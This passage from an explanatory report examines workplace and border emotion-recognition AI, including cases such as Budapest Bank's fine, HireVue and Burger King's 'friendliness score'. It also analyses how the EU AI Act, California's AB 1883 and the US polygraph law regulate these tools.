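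*n* = 7.84 × 0.034375 / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

So the trial would have to follow about 21,600 workers for a year, and more if it assigned whole sites instead of individuals. A trial with a few hundred people would probably miss even a worthwhile benefit, such as preventing a quarter of injuries. The lack of evidence that the devices reduce accidents therefore doesn't show that they fail.

Good detection may also fail to prevent injuries if nobody acts on it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Workplace wearables*, gives the example of a workstation where many employees bend awkwardly. Warning each of them repeatedly does not fix the workstation. Too many alerts can make matters worse. Mendes and colleagues list reduced awareness of surroundings and over-reliance on the device among the risks.

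The evidence for stress wearables is weaker than the evidence for devices that detect physical hazards, because stress readings are only loosely related to how stressed people feel. An employer could still offer watches to staff who want them, but a manager who used the readings to find struggling employees would miss many of those employees.

### Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank recorded every customer service call, and software analysed the new recordings each night. The Hungarian data protection authority learned of this during another procedure and opened an investigation in 2021. The authority summarised the case in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published on the European Data Protection Board's website. *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds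 details of the software's scoring.

The process had four steps:

1. The software measured the speed, volume and tone of speech, and looked for keywords, silences and people talking over each other.
2. It estimated the customer's emotional state and ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry.
3. Employees reviewed the ranking and chose customers for a call back, in which the bank tried to find out what was wrong.
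4. The system stored the results with the recording for 45 days, during which staff could replay the call.

The bank also used the analysis to assess its own employees. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice* reports that the bank used the results to check call quality, rate employees' work and make call handlers more efficient. Lewis Silkin also reports that the software analysed employees' voices to measure their performance, and that the bank had no system of safeguards for these employees.

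An error by the software could have meant an unnecessary phone call for a contented customer labelled angry, but a worse rating for a call handler, perhaps for having a loud voice or dealing with more complaints than colleagues did. The authority's summary gives no error rate for the software and no figures on whether the calls back kept any customers.

The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data, but each call had a number that could be traced to the customer. The bank said it had not told customers about the analysis because doing so would have made the introduction to calls too long. Customers also had no technical way to object. The bank's own assessment had recognised a high risk to people's rights, but the authority found that the safeguards it described had not been put into practice.

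The bank's assessment also stated that no automated decision-making would take place, since employees chose whom to call. The authority disagreed because the ranking influenced their choice. Lewis Silkin finds this reading of the law questionable because the relevant rule concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing. But the authority's view is convincing as a description of what happened. Employees worked from a list ordered by the software, so they might not have noticed a furious customer whose calm voice led to a low ranking.

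On 8 February 2022, the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, or about 650,000 euros. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions, and allowed the processing to continue only if it complied with data protection law. The bank also had to limit its analysis of employees to what the purpose required and inform them properly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority also required the bank to weigh its interests separately against those of its employees, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. CMS later listed the fine as the highest in Hungary under the EU's data protection regulation.

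The authority also concluded that the technology was not adequate for the bank's aims. This was a legal judgment about proportionality and was not based on a test on labelled calls, so it does not measure how often the software was wrong.

### Prompts and friendliness scores

Some employers give call-centre agents feedback during calls. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* reports that the insurer MetLife has for years used software that analyses agents' voices for energy, pace and tone. If an agent sounds tired, the software shows a picture of a coffee cup on the screen. The agent can ignore the picture if it is wrong, so an occasional error does little harm. But the prompt encourages agents to sound more energetic, which is different from being less tired. The article includes neither MetLife's results nor a comparison with untargeted reminders.

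Burger King's system shows that a product may measure much less than its name suggests. WBUR's *AI comes to the Burger King drive-thru* (2026) described a trial of headsets that give workers a "friendliness score". According to AInauten's *Burger King will use AI to monitor employee 'friendliness'* (2026), the company said it had trained the AI to recognise phrases such as "please" and "thank you", and that managers could follow their restaurant's performance.

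Counting phrases is much easier than inferring a feeling, and the count could be very accurate, but it would still be a poor measure of friendliness. A worker who recites every phrase in a bored voice could outscore one who jokes with a regular customer and forgets to say "please". If Burger King called the result a "courtesy phrase count", most of the validity problem would disappear, and managers would better understand what it measured.

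### Video interviews

HireVue sells software that assesses recorded job interviews. The software once analysed applicants' facial movements as well as their speech to predict how well they would do the job. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained about the practice to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis. The company said that language analysis had improved and that the visual data no longer added enough to its predictions.

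The explanation comes from the vendor, which had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a technical improvement rather than a response to criticism. It is still plausible, because facial movements are only loosely related to what people feel. It is also narrower than what many critics claim, since a face could carry some information about an applicant and still add nothing useful once the software has the applicant's words.

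Disputes continued after facial analysis was removed. The Decoder reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has accused HireVue and its client Intuit of denying a promotion to a deaf employee, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims. Speech analysis could plausibly produce errors for someone whose speech differs from the speech in the training data, but one disputed allegation does not establish that it did so here.

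Applicants also adapt. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that AI interviews became so common in South Korea that job coaches often make their clients practise for them. Interview results therefore depend partly on whether an applicant has had coaching.

### How workers respond to monitoring

Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew their employers used emotion AI. The other nine imagined it being added to the monitoring they already had, such as security cameras that could also detect moods. To avoid leading the workers, the interviewers did not mention "AI" or "surveillance" unless the worker did first.

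The workers saw emotion AI as a deep violation of privacy. Many jobs already involve emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings or how one shows them to suit the employer, as when a waiter smiles at a rude customer. The researchers found that monitoring can enforce this labour, and that workers may also use it to protect themselves, by displaying an acceptable emotion to hide the real one from the system. If many workers do this, the employer's data will increasingly reflect how well they act rather than how they feel.

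Fifteen interviews can reveal kinds of harm, but not how common they are. Corvite and colleagues collected written answers from 395 US adults. Participants first considered scenarios in which emotion AI might benefit workers, then described the benefits and risks they saw for themselves. Even so, about 32 percent saw no benefit. Others mentioned better wellbeing, a better working environment or less bias, but they also had many concerns. Some expected to fake their emotions or quit.

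The researchers oversampled people of colour, people with experience of mental illness, and transgender and non-binary people. This gave more weight to groups that might face greater risks, but it also means the 32 percent figure is not an estimate for all US workers.

In The Conversation's *Emotion tracking AI on the job*, Andalibi, who worked on both studies, quotes some participants. One with several health conditions expected that being analysed would "ironically have a negative effect on my mental health". Another, with a diagnosed mental health condition, feared that an employer might "decide that I am no longer a good fit at work". The University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* adds that workers' anxiety and the effort to make the system "read them favorably" could reduce their performance. These were mostly predictions about hypothetical systems,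 and neither study measured performance or health before and after monitoring began.

Some independent evidence does support the fear of misjudgement. In a study by Lauren Rhue, described in The Decoder, emotion recognition software rated Black basketball players as angrier than their white teammates, in some cases even when they were smiling. If an employer used such software to rate friendliness, Black employees would have to smile more to get the same score.

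Corvite and colleagues argue that some harms would remain even if emotion AI were accurate and unbiased. Loss of privacy is the clearest example, because a system that correctly detected a worker's grief would reveal more about the worker than a system that guessed.

This criticism mostly does not apply to fatigue alarms, because drivers do not have to seem cheerful and are the first to benefit from staying awake. But Mendes and colleagues report that workers worry about employers using safety devices to measure downtime or productivity. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring, told The Irish Times that cameras that track expressions could be useful if employers never used them for "negative feedback". For fatigue cameras, such a rule would also help keep the data reliable, because drivers who lose pay for every alarm have a good reason to hide their eyes behind sunglasses.

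## What the EU AI Act prohibits and regulates

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to their purpose and the risks they pose. Emotion recognition has no single status under it. The same sensor can be illegal in an office, legal under strict conditions at a border, and largely outside the Act in the cab of a lorry. Six questions determine which rules apply:

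1. Does the system use biometric data?
2. Does it infer an emotion or intention, or only a physical state such as fatigue?
3. Is the setting a workplace or a place of education?
4. If so, does the system serve a medical or safety purpose?
5. If the system is legal, does it count as "high-risk"?
6. What must its operator tell the people it analyses?

Much of the guidance on how to read the Act comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) interpret the bans, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) interpret the rules for high-risk systems.

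### Which data count as biometric

Article 3(34) of the Act defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's examples include heartbeats, ECG and EEG recordings, voice, eye movements and typing rhythm, so the definition covers data from wristbands and EEG caps as well as cameras. Electrodermal activity very probably counts too, because sweating is a physiological process, although it is not among the examples.

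The emotion recognition rules cover software that infers anger from a person's typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from written text, such as the wording of an email. Burger King's headsets, which recognise phrases such as "please", would probably also fall outside the rules if the company used them in the EU, because they rely on words rather than tone of voice.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act. It covers only data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person, which an average pulse rarely does. The Commission applies each law's definition in its own field. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that under Recital 14 of the AI Act, one of the introductory passages that explain the law's purpose, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court required the data to identify the person, many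 emotion recognition systems would escape the ban. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because whether software can recognise an employee has little to do with whether it should infer the employee's feelings.

The AI Act and the GDPR can apply to the same system. An employer who complies with the AI Act still needs a legal basis under the GDPR for processing the data. Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank under the GDPR two years before the AI Act became law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority did not classify the voice data as biometric. The GDPR's special protection for biometric data may therefore not cover much of what these systems record, although some of it might qualify as health data.

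### Emotions and physical states

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Recital 18 lists examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, embarrassment and contempt. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of obvious expressions and gestures. Software that counts how often a newsreader smiles is therefore outside the definition unless the software also infers that the newsreader is happy.

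The Act therefore regulates the inference from signal to feeling more strictly than the measurement of the signal. This fits the evidence, since the inference is usually the weaker step. But the Act also allows software to record the signal and leave the inference to a person. For example, the European Commission's 2026 draft describes a police tool that transcribes interviews and flags changes in tone without assessing truthfulness. The draft doesn't class this tool as a lie detector, though it might still count as emotion recognition. An officer who believes that a higher voice means lying could infer deception from the flag, without anyone having tested how often that inference is right.

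Small differences in a system's output can also change how the Act classifies it. Under the draft, software that detects raised arms or a fighting stance falls outside the policing category, but a body camera that labels someone's posture "aggressive" to predict a fight is an emotion recognition system, because it infers anger. Companies cannot avoid the rules by calling anger an "angry attitude".

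Stress is the hardest state to classify, because Recital 18 lists it as neither an emotion nor a physical state. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not allow general monitoring of employees' stress levels, even for health or safety. Yet the 2026 draft would allow the use of wearables or facial analysis to monitor police officers' "fatigue or stress levels" for occupational health and safety. Its stated reasons are that Recital 18 puts such systems outside emotion recognition and that the medical and safety exception covers them.

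Those reasons conflict. If stress is a physical state, the systems need no exception. If it is an emotion, the exception makes them legal, but they should still be classed as high-risk, as the draft explains elsewhere. The Commission may have been thinking of armed officers whose stress could endanger someone. That would fit the 2025 guidelines, but the example is not limited to such cases.

### The dispute over intentions

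The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only systems that "infer emotions". The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out. This would matter for software that analyzes employees' faces in video calls to predict who is about to resign.

In paragraph 245 of its 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions", as the law firm Freshfields reports in *EU AI Act unpacked #25* (2025). The Commission argues that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Forum writes that the guidelines seem to focus solely on emotions, but several paragraphs mention intentions. The Forum is right, however, that the Commission never defines "intention". The guidelines' closest example of inferring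 an intention is a system that infers that a student "is furious and about to become violent", which combines an emotion with a prediction.

The Dutch data protection authority also reads the ban as covering intentions. However, the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Act's wording better supports the Forum's narrower reading, because lawmakers used both "emotions" and "intentions" in the definition but only "emotions" in the ban. Judges may also hesitate to extend a ban that carries heavy fines. The Commission's reading has the better practical result, because it prevents companies from avoiding the ban by selling employers an "unhappiness detector" as a "resignation detector".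 Until the Court decides, employers who rely on the narrower reading are taking a considerable risk.

### Work and education

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) has applied since 2 February 2025, to companies that sell these systems as well as to the employers and schools that use them. The Commission interprets both settings broadly. "Workplace" includes vehicles, shops and home offices, and the ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. "Education" includes vocational training and admissions tests. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give these examples:

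| Banned | Not banned by Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|
| Tracking call-centre agents' anger from their voices | Tracking customers' anger from their voices |
| Tracking the happiness of supermarket staff with cameras | Using cameras to spot a customer who may be about to commit a robbery, with safeguards and without tracking staff |
| Inferring students' interest and attention | Tracking students' gaze in an online exam to detect cheating |
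| A language app that infers emotions, if a school requires students to use it | The same app, if someone uses it outside an education institution |

A European school could therefore not use Affective AutoTutor to infer boredom from students' faces, even if the program helped some of them learn. It is less clear whether the ban covers a system that detects mind-wandering from eye movements. The Commission applies the ban when a school uses emotion recognition to infer attention, although attention is not obviously an emotion.

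The Commission also allows emotion recognition for some kinds of training. For example, a call-centre agent could practise with it if the results had no effect on the agent's job and human resources staff never saw them. Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training, so a court might not accept the Commission's view.

Budapest Bank's software analysed both agents and customers in call-centre conversations. Under the AI Act, its analysis of employees' emotions would be illegal, while its analysis of customers would be high-risk. Some systems capture workers, such as security staff at a football stadium, only incidentally. The Commission considers these systems outside the ban if workers are not their main target, but the operator must make sure the workers suffer no disadvantage.

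The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers emotion recognition as a secondary function, for example in a program that mainly transcribes meetings. A footnote in the 2025 guidelines suggests that the ban does cover sellers of such programs, because it extends one of the ban's conditions to technology that is "capable of inferring emotions". Sellers might then not avoid the ban by turning the function off by default.

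### The medical and safety exceptions

An employer or school may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. For therapeutic uses, it requires a medical device with a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that the device meets EU requirements. It allows systems that help employees or students with autism, and those that improve accessibility for blind or deaf people. It does not allow employers to use emotion recognition to detect burnout or depression, or to measure job satisfaction.

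Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. An employer may not measure anxiety or boredom in an ordinary office, but may do so where high stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as in work with dangerous chemicals. The employer must then consider less intrusive methods, limit the monitoring to what is strictly necessary, and not use the data to assess performance. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a summary by Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), adds that the system must contribute substantially to people's lives and health.

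The exception depends mainly on the system's purpose, but using an unreliable stress detector for safety in a chemical plant does not make it more reliable. Regulators could address this by strictly enforcing the requirement of necessity, since a device that cannot tell when a worker is dangerously stressed would be hard to justify as necessary for preventing accidents.

National governments can adopt laws that protect workers more. For example, they could prohibit employers from using emotion recognition even for medical purposes.

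### Whether the reasons fit the ban

Recital 44 gives scientific and political reasons for the ban. It notes that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations and within one person, and it lists the technology's main shortcomings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability".

The research supports these criticisms. For example, scowls are neither a reliable nor a specific sign of anger, and the emotion models that Kunc and colleagues tested in daily life did not generalise to new people.

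The ban covers only work and education because of the recital's other argument, that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. These shortcomings cannot explain that limit, since a scowl is no better as evidence of anger in an airport than in an office. But an employee who refuses monitoring may lose a job, and a student may lose a place on a course. This is a good reason to treat an office differently from a video game or a private smartwatch, which people can turn off.

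The recital's reasoning is a poor basis for treating an office more strictly than a border. A traveller who refuses an interview may not get into the country, and an asylum seeker may have far more to lose than an employee. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission describes people in migration procedures as potentially "in a particularly vulnerable position" and acknowledges "documented risks of inaccuracy and bias" in lie detectors used there. Both of the recital's arguments therefore apply at least as strongly at the border. Lawmakers may have given more weight to security, a legitimate aim, but a detector contributes to security only if it works, and the published evidence on iBorderCtrl does not show that it worked.

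The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted a much wider ban. In a joint opinion quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended prohibiting it, with exceptions such as health and research. Such a ban would remove the inconsistency at the border, but it might also prevent adults from choosing to play a horror game that estimates their fear, where a mistake does little harm.

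The ban can also be criticized as too wide, because an employee who wants a warning of burnout cannot get one from a system the employer provides, even if the employee volunteers and the system is accurate. The main reply is that employees may not feel free to refuse. They may also worry about what happens to their data, however accurate the system is. Employees can still buy a device privately, and employers can still ask people how they are coping. Workers probably lose little from the ban at present, because current stress scores are only loosely related to how stressed people feel. That could change if the technology improved a great deal.

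### High-risk emotion recognition

Emotion recognition systems that are not banned are usually high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, make sure the system is accurate enough for its purpose, and design it so that people can oversee it. The GDPR or national law may still forbid a system that the Act classifies as high-risk.

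A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not change it. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as removing noise from a recording. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption.

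The draft guidelines classify several products that people already use or could soon encounter:

| System | Status in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Smartwatch that tells its wearer they seem sad, happy or bored | High-risk |
| Call-centre software that infers customers' emotions from their voices | High-risk |
| Cameras that assess the mood of a concert audience from individual faces and voices | High-risk |
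| Software that measures players' excitement or frustration to improve a game | High-risk |
| AI companion that infers emotions from voice or video calls | May be high-risk |
| Camera that detects a driver's drowsiness | Not emotion recognition |

The smartwatch may be the most surprising entry, because the Commission considers inferring emotion intrusive even if only the wearer sees the result. A maker can reduce its legal risk by claiming less. Oura, for example, tells users that its ring cannot detect psychological stress, and a company that reports only "bodily load" could argue that it infers no emotion. This gives companies an incentive to describe their scores accurately, although users may still read a high score as a sign that they are upset.

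Whether an AI companion is classified as high-risk depends on the kind of data it uses. The draft does not classify text-only companions as high-risk, even if they respond to a user's sadness, but one that analyzed the user's voice for sadness might be. This distinction follows from the Act's focus on biometric data, although it is hard to justify by the effect on the user, since a written confession may reveal more than a tone of voice.

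These classifications may change. The European Commission has said that the examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December.

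### Lie detectors in policing and migration

Annex III lists "polygraphs or similar tools" separately, in point 6(b) for use by or for law enforcement authorities and in point 7(a) for migration, asylum and border control. The draft's examples of similar tools include voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging and the analysis of facial micro-expressions. A system like iBorderCtrl would clearly be high-risk.

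So would a tool that only gives a border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator" during an interview. The Commission reasons that guards may rely too much on the output even if they make the final decision. Lie-detection experiments support that concern, since people who saw an algorithm's verdict made more accusations.

The Commission distinguishes lie detectors, which infer deception, from systems that infer emotions such as anger. But it accepts that a lie detector that uses fear as a sign of lying may also fall under point 1. According to the draft, a border system that falls under both points needs an assessment by an independent body. This gives companies an incentive to claim that their products detect deception directly, because disclosing that they detect fear may lead to an outside assessment. The claim to detect deception directly is harder to support scientifically than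 the claim to detect fear.

Other bans in Article 5 may still apply at a border. A tool that predicts "criminal intent" from gaze or speech may fall under Article 5(1)(d), which prohibits predicting crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. A European version of FAST, the US project to detect "malintent", might therefore be illegal. Ranking migrants by trustworthiness over time may amount to illegal social scoring. But a detector that mistakes nervousness or a cultural habit for lying is not illegal for that reason alone. The Commission considers such a detector under the ban on exploiting vulnerable people and concludes that these mistakes do not necessarily distort anyone's behaviour.

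Annex III also covers these tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other EU or national law. Border authorities would therefore need permission under one of those laws, as the iBorderCtrl consortium expected.

### What people must be told

Under Article 50(3), an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. A shop, for example, could not secretly analyse customers' faces to infer their emotions. The duty does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards.

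The duty is modest, since a sign reading "this call centre uses emotion recognition" might satisfy it. Callers would not learn from the sign that the software had labelled them angry or how often it was wrong. A person may be able to learn more by requesting their results under the GDPR, as the reporter who tested iBorderCtrl did.

### Dates and enforcement

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU published the amendment on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current schedule:

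| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for breaking the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to inform people |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The amendment postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the rules it covers, so without standards they have more difficulty knowing how much testing is enough. The delay also means that, until December 2027, a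 border authority could use a lie detector without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, if other laws allowed it.

The maximum fine for violating the ban on emotion recognition is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for the newest prohibition in Article 5, on AI-generated intimate images.

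Enforcement has only just begun. In Denmark, the digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) supervises the ban on emotion recognition and the data protection authority supervises the ban on predicting crimes, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. No regulator appears to have announced a fine for emotion recognition under the Act.

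Some companies may be ignoring the ban. Scott wrote in *EU AI Act Shock* (April 2026) that companies were still selling dashboards that infer call-centre agents' emotions from their voices, under names such as "agent wellbeing". The article is a polemic in the trade press and does not establish how common such products are in Europe. If its description is accurate, calling these products wellbeing tools does not exempt them from the ban, because the Commission explicitly excludes general wellbeing from the medical exception.

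### One wristband, three uses

Suppose a company sells the same wristband, which records pulse, sweating and movement, with different software to detect drowsiness, stress or dishonesty. The data are biometric in every case, but the legal status depends on what the company says the wristband infers and who uses it.

| Inference | User | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Haulage company, to warn drivers | Outside the emotion recognition rules |
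| Stress | Office employer, to monitor staff | Banned |
| Stress | Chemical plant, to prevent accidents | Allowed if strictly necessary, high-risk |
| Stress | Wearer, for personal use | High-risk if it reports emotions, unclear if it reports bodily load |
| Dishonesty | Police or border authority | High-risk, if other law permits it |
| Dishonesty | Employer, to screen applicants | Probably banned |

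The haulage company has the easiest case, because fatigue is a physical state. It would still have to comply with the GDPR. If it also used the number of alarms to decide bonuses, the system could become high-risk under another part of Annex III, which covers worker management.

The Act treats fatigue favourably, so a company might be tempted to sell the stress wristband as a fatigue detector. A regulator could ask the company for evidence that the score tracks drowsiness. The label would be hard to defend if the score instead rose whenever a manager called.

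For stress, the office employer could argue that the wristband measures only a physical state and point to the draft's example of police officers. This argument would probably fail, because the 2025 guidelines specifically reject general stress monitoring at work. The chemical plant has a better argument, but only for people whose stress would create a specific danger. It could not give wristbands to its accountants or use the readings in anyone's performance review.

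The law is least certain for the employer who wants to test applicants' honesty. Points 6(b) and 7(a) do not cover private employers, so the wristband's legal status depends on whether it infers an emotion or intention. If it treats fear as a sign of lying, it infers an emotion, and the ban on emotion recognition in recruitment applies. If the software goes directly from pulse to "dishonest", the company might argue that dishonesty is not an emotion, but the ban would probably still apply under the Commission's interpretation because lying involves an intention to deceive. Under the Future of Privacy Forum's narrower reading, the wristband might fall outside the ban, and the employer would then have to follow the rules for high-risk recruitment systems from December 2027.

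## Rules in the United States and other countries

California has adopted a workplace ban that resembles the EU's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026), although a trade article published two days later still described the bill as awaiting signature (Santiago, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law firm Barnes & Thornburg, 2026), the usual date for California laws passed in 2026, because it sets no other starting date.

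### What California's law covers

The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict emotional states or to collect "neural data". A surveillance tool is anything, other than a person watching directly, that collects data about employees' communications, biometrics or behaviour. The law applies to private companies, labour contractors, and state and local government.

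The text of California's ban does not limit it to predictions from biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it that way. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's mood from emails, which the EU ban does not. In other ways it is narrower than the EU ban, because it does not protect students and appears to leave out job applicants and independent contractors. It also exempts some work on aircraft, space, defence and national security where a federal law or contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary.

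| Tool | Likely status in California from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Software that infers call-centre agents' anger from their voices | Banned |
| The same software, used only on customers | Not covered |
| Software that infers employees' moods from their emails | Banned |
| Wristband that infers employees' anxiety from pulse and sweat | Banned |
| EEG cap that detects miners' fatigue | Banned unless the safety clause applies |
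| Camera that detects a driver's closed eyes | Allowed |

#### Whether pulse and sweat are neural data

The law defines neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, and excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". This definition clearly covers EEG. The peripheral nervous system consists of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, including those that control the heart and sweat glands. It is unclear whether a sensor on the skin measures the activity of those nerves or only its effects.

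A pulse sensor probably does not collect neural data. It detects the movement of blood, and any estimate of parasympathetic activity from the timing of heartbeats is inferred from non-neural information.

Skin conductance is a closer case, because physiologists routinely treat it as a measure of sympathetic arousal. A strict reading would also give the word "peripheral" little effect, since few workplace devices record from peripheral nerves directly. But the sensor measures the skin, so someone still has to infer the nerve activity.

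The law's history supports the strict reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, gives an EEG headband as its example of neural technology. It also quotes the bill's sponsor, a federation of labour unions, which lists heart rate and skin conductance under emotion recognition and describes neural technology as capturing "brain activity". Skin conductance is therefore probably outside the definition too, although no court has decided the question. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of emotional AI at work* treats even facial expressions and voice as neural data, which the exclusion seems to rule out.

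The law bans employers from using AI to infer emotion from any signal, so for that purpose it doesn't matter whether skin conductance counts as neural data. It does matter for other purposes, such as using AI and a sweat sensor to detect heat strain. If skin conductance were neural data, an employer could do this only if the safety clause allowed it.

#### The safety clause

Under the clause, the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Lawyers and journalists have read this in two ways. Santiago writes that employers can still use AI surveillance for safety. Barnes & Thornburg take the final condition to apply to safety tools too, so an employer may use a safety tool only if it neither infers emotions nor collects neural data.

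The choice of reading decides whether a mining company may use the EEG cap. The comma after "safety" favours Santiago's reading, and under the other reading the clause would be redundant, because it would allow only tools that the ban does not cover. The April draft explicitly denied the safety exception to tools that inferred emotions or collected neural data, and the final text lacks that wording. But the drafting history is mixed. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) lists ensuring safety among the exemptions in its summary of a later draft, but leaves it out of its summary of the next one.

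If safety is a separate exception, it is looser than the EU's, because the text does not require the employer to show that the monitoring is strictly necessary or that the device works. An employer could then defend a poor stress detector by saying that it is used for safety.

#### Penalties and the role of accuracy

An employer may have to pay up to 500 dollars for each violation, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. For a call centre that analyses the voices of 200 agents for 20 working days, the maximum would be 100,000 dollars if each agent counts as one violation, or 2 million dollars if each agent counts as one violation per day. Courts can also award punitive damages and order the employer to stop.

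The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Earlier drafts also let employees sue, but amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Under the final text, an employee still "may recover a penalty", though it is somewhat unclear how.

Lawmakers also dropped proposed limits on facial recognition, on inferences from the way people walk, and on inferences about religion or disability. Business groups had argued that the bill would affect useful tools, such as software that detects shouting or unsafe driving. Local governments said some of the technologies "conjure images from science fiction", but the Assembly committee replied that companies were already selling them.

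The committee called the practices "scientifically questionable" and described the tools' accuracy as an open question, but the ban would apply even to a perfectly accurate mood detector. The argument that best fits this rule came from Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the bill, which said that a person's feelings on a given day are private whether or not a machine can read them.

AB 1883's definition of neural data also has a history in consumer privacy law. Pluribus News' *Which tech bills Newsom signed, vetoed* reports that in 2024 California became the second state, after Colorado, to protect the privacy of brain data. California's 2024 law gives consumers rights over this data, whereas AB 1883 forbids employers to collect it with AI, even if the employee agrees.

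### Lie detectors at work in the United States

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from asking employees or applicants to take a lie detector test, or punishing them for refusing. The Act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device, if someone uses the results to give an opinion on a person's honesty.

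This makes the wristband that labels applicants dishonest an easier case in the United States than in the EU. The employer could not rely on the argument that dishonesty is neither an emotion nor an intention, because the Act's only test is whether the device is used to judge honesty. The Act does not cover written honesty questionnaires, so the employer could use one instead. Software that judges honesty from an applicant's written answers might also fall outside the Act.

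The Act has several exemptions:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees.
- The federal government may test some contractors who work on defence, intelligence or counterintelligence.
- Some security companies and drug manufacturers may test applicants for sensitive jobs.
- A private employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test during an investigation of a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

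Private employers who rely on these exemptions may use only a polygraph and must follow detailed rules. The employee can stop the test at any time, and the examiner may not ask about religion, politics or union membership. The employer may not dismiss an employee for failing the test without other evidence.

Doubts about accuracy were central to the debate. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found some evidence that polygraphs worked in criminal investigations but very little that they worked in employee screening. The exemption for thefts fits this finding, because the questions concern a specific event and the employer must already have a reason to suspect the person. The exemption for governments doesn't fit it, because agencies can use polygraphs to look for spies among thousands of loyal employees, where nearly every flag will be a false alarm.

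Congress was also concerned about consent. An applicant who needs a job can hardly refuse a test, so Congress did not let the applicant's agreement alone make a test legal. The EU and California later took the same approach to emotion recognition.

### Polygraph evidence in court

#### United States v. Scheffer

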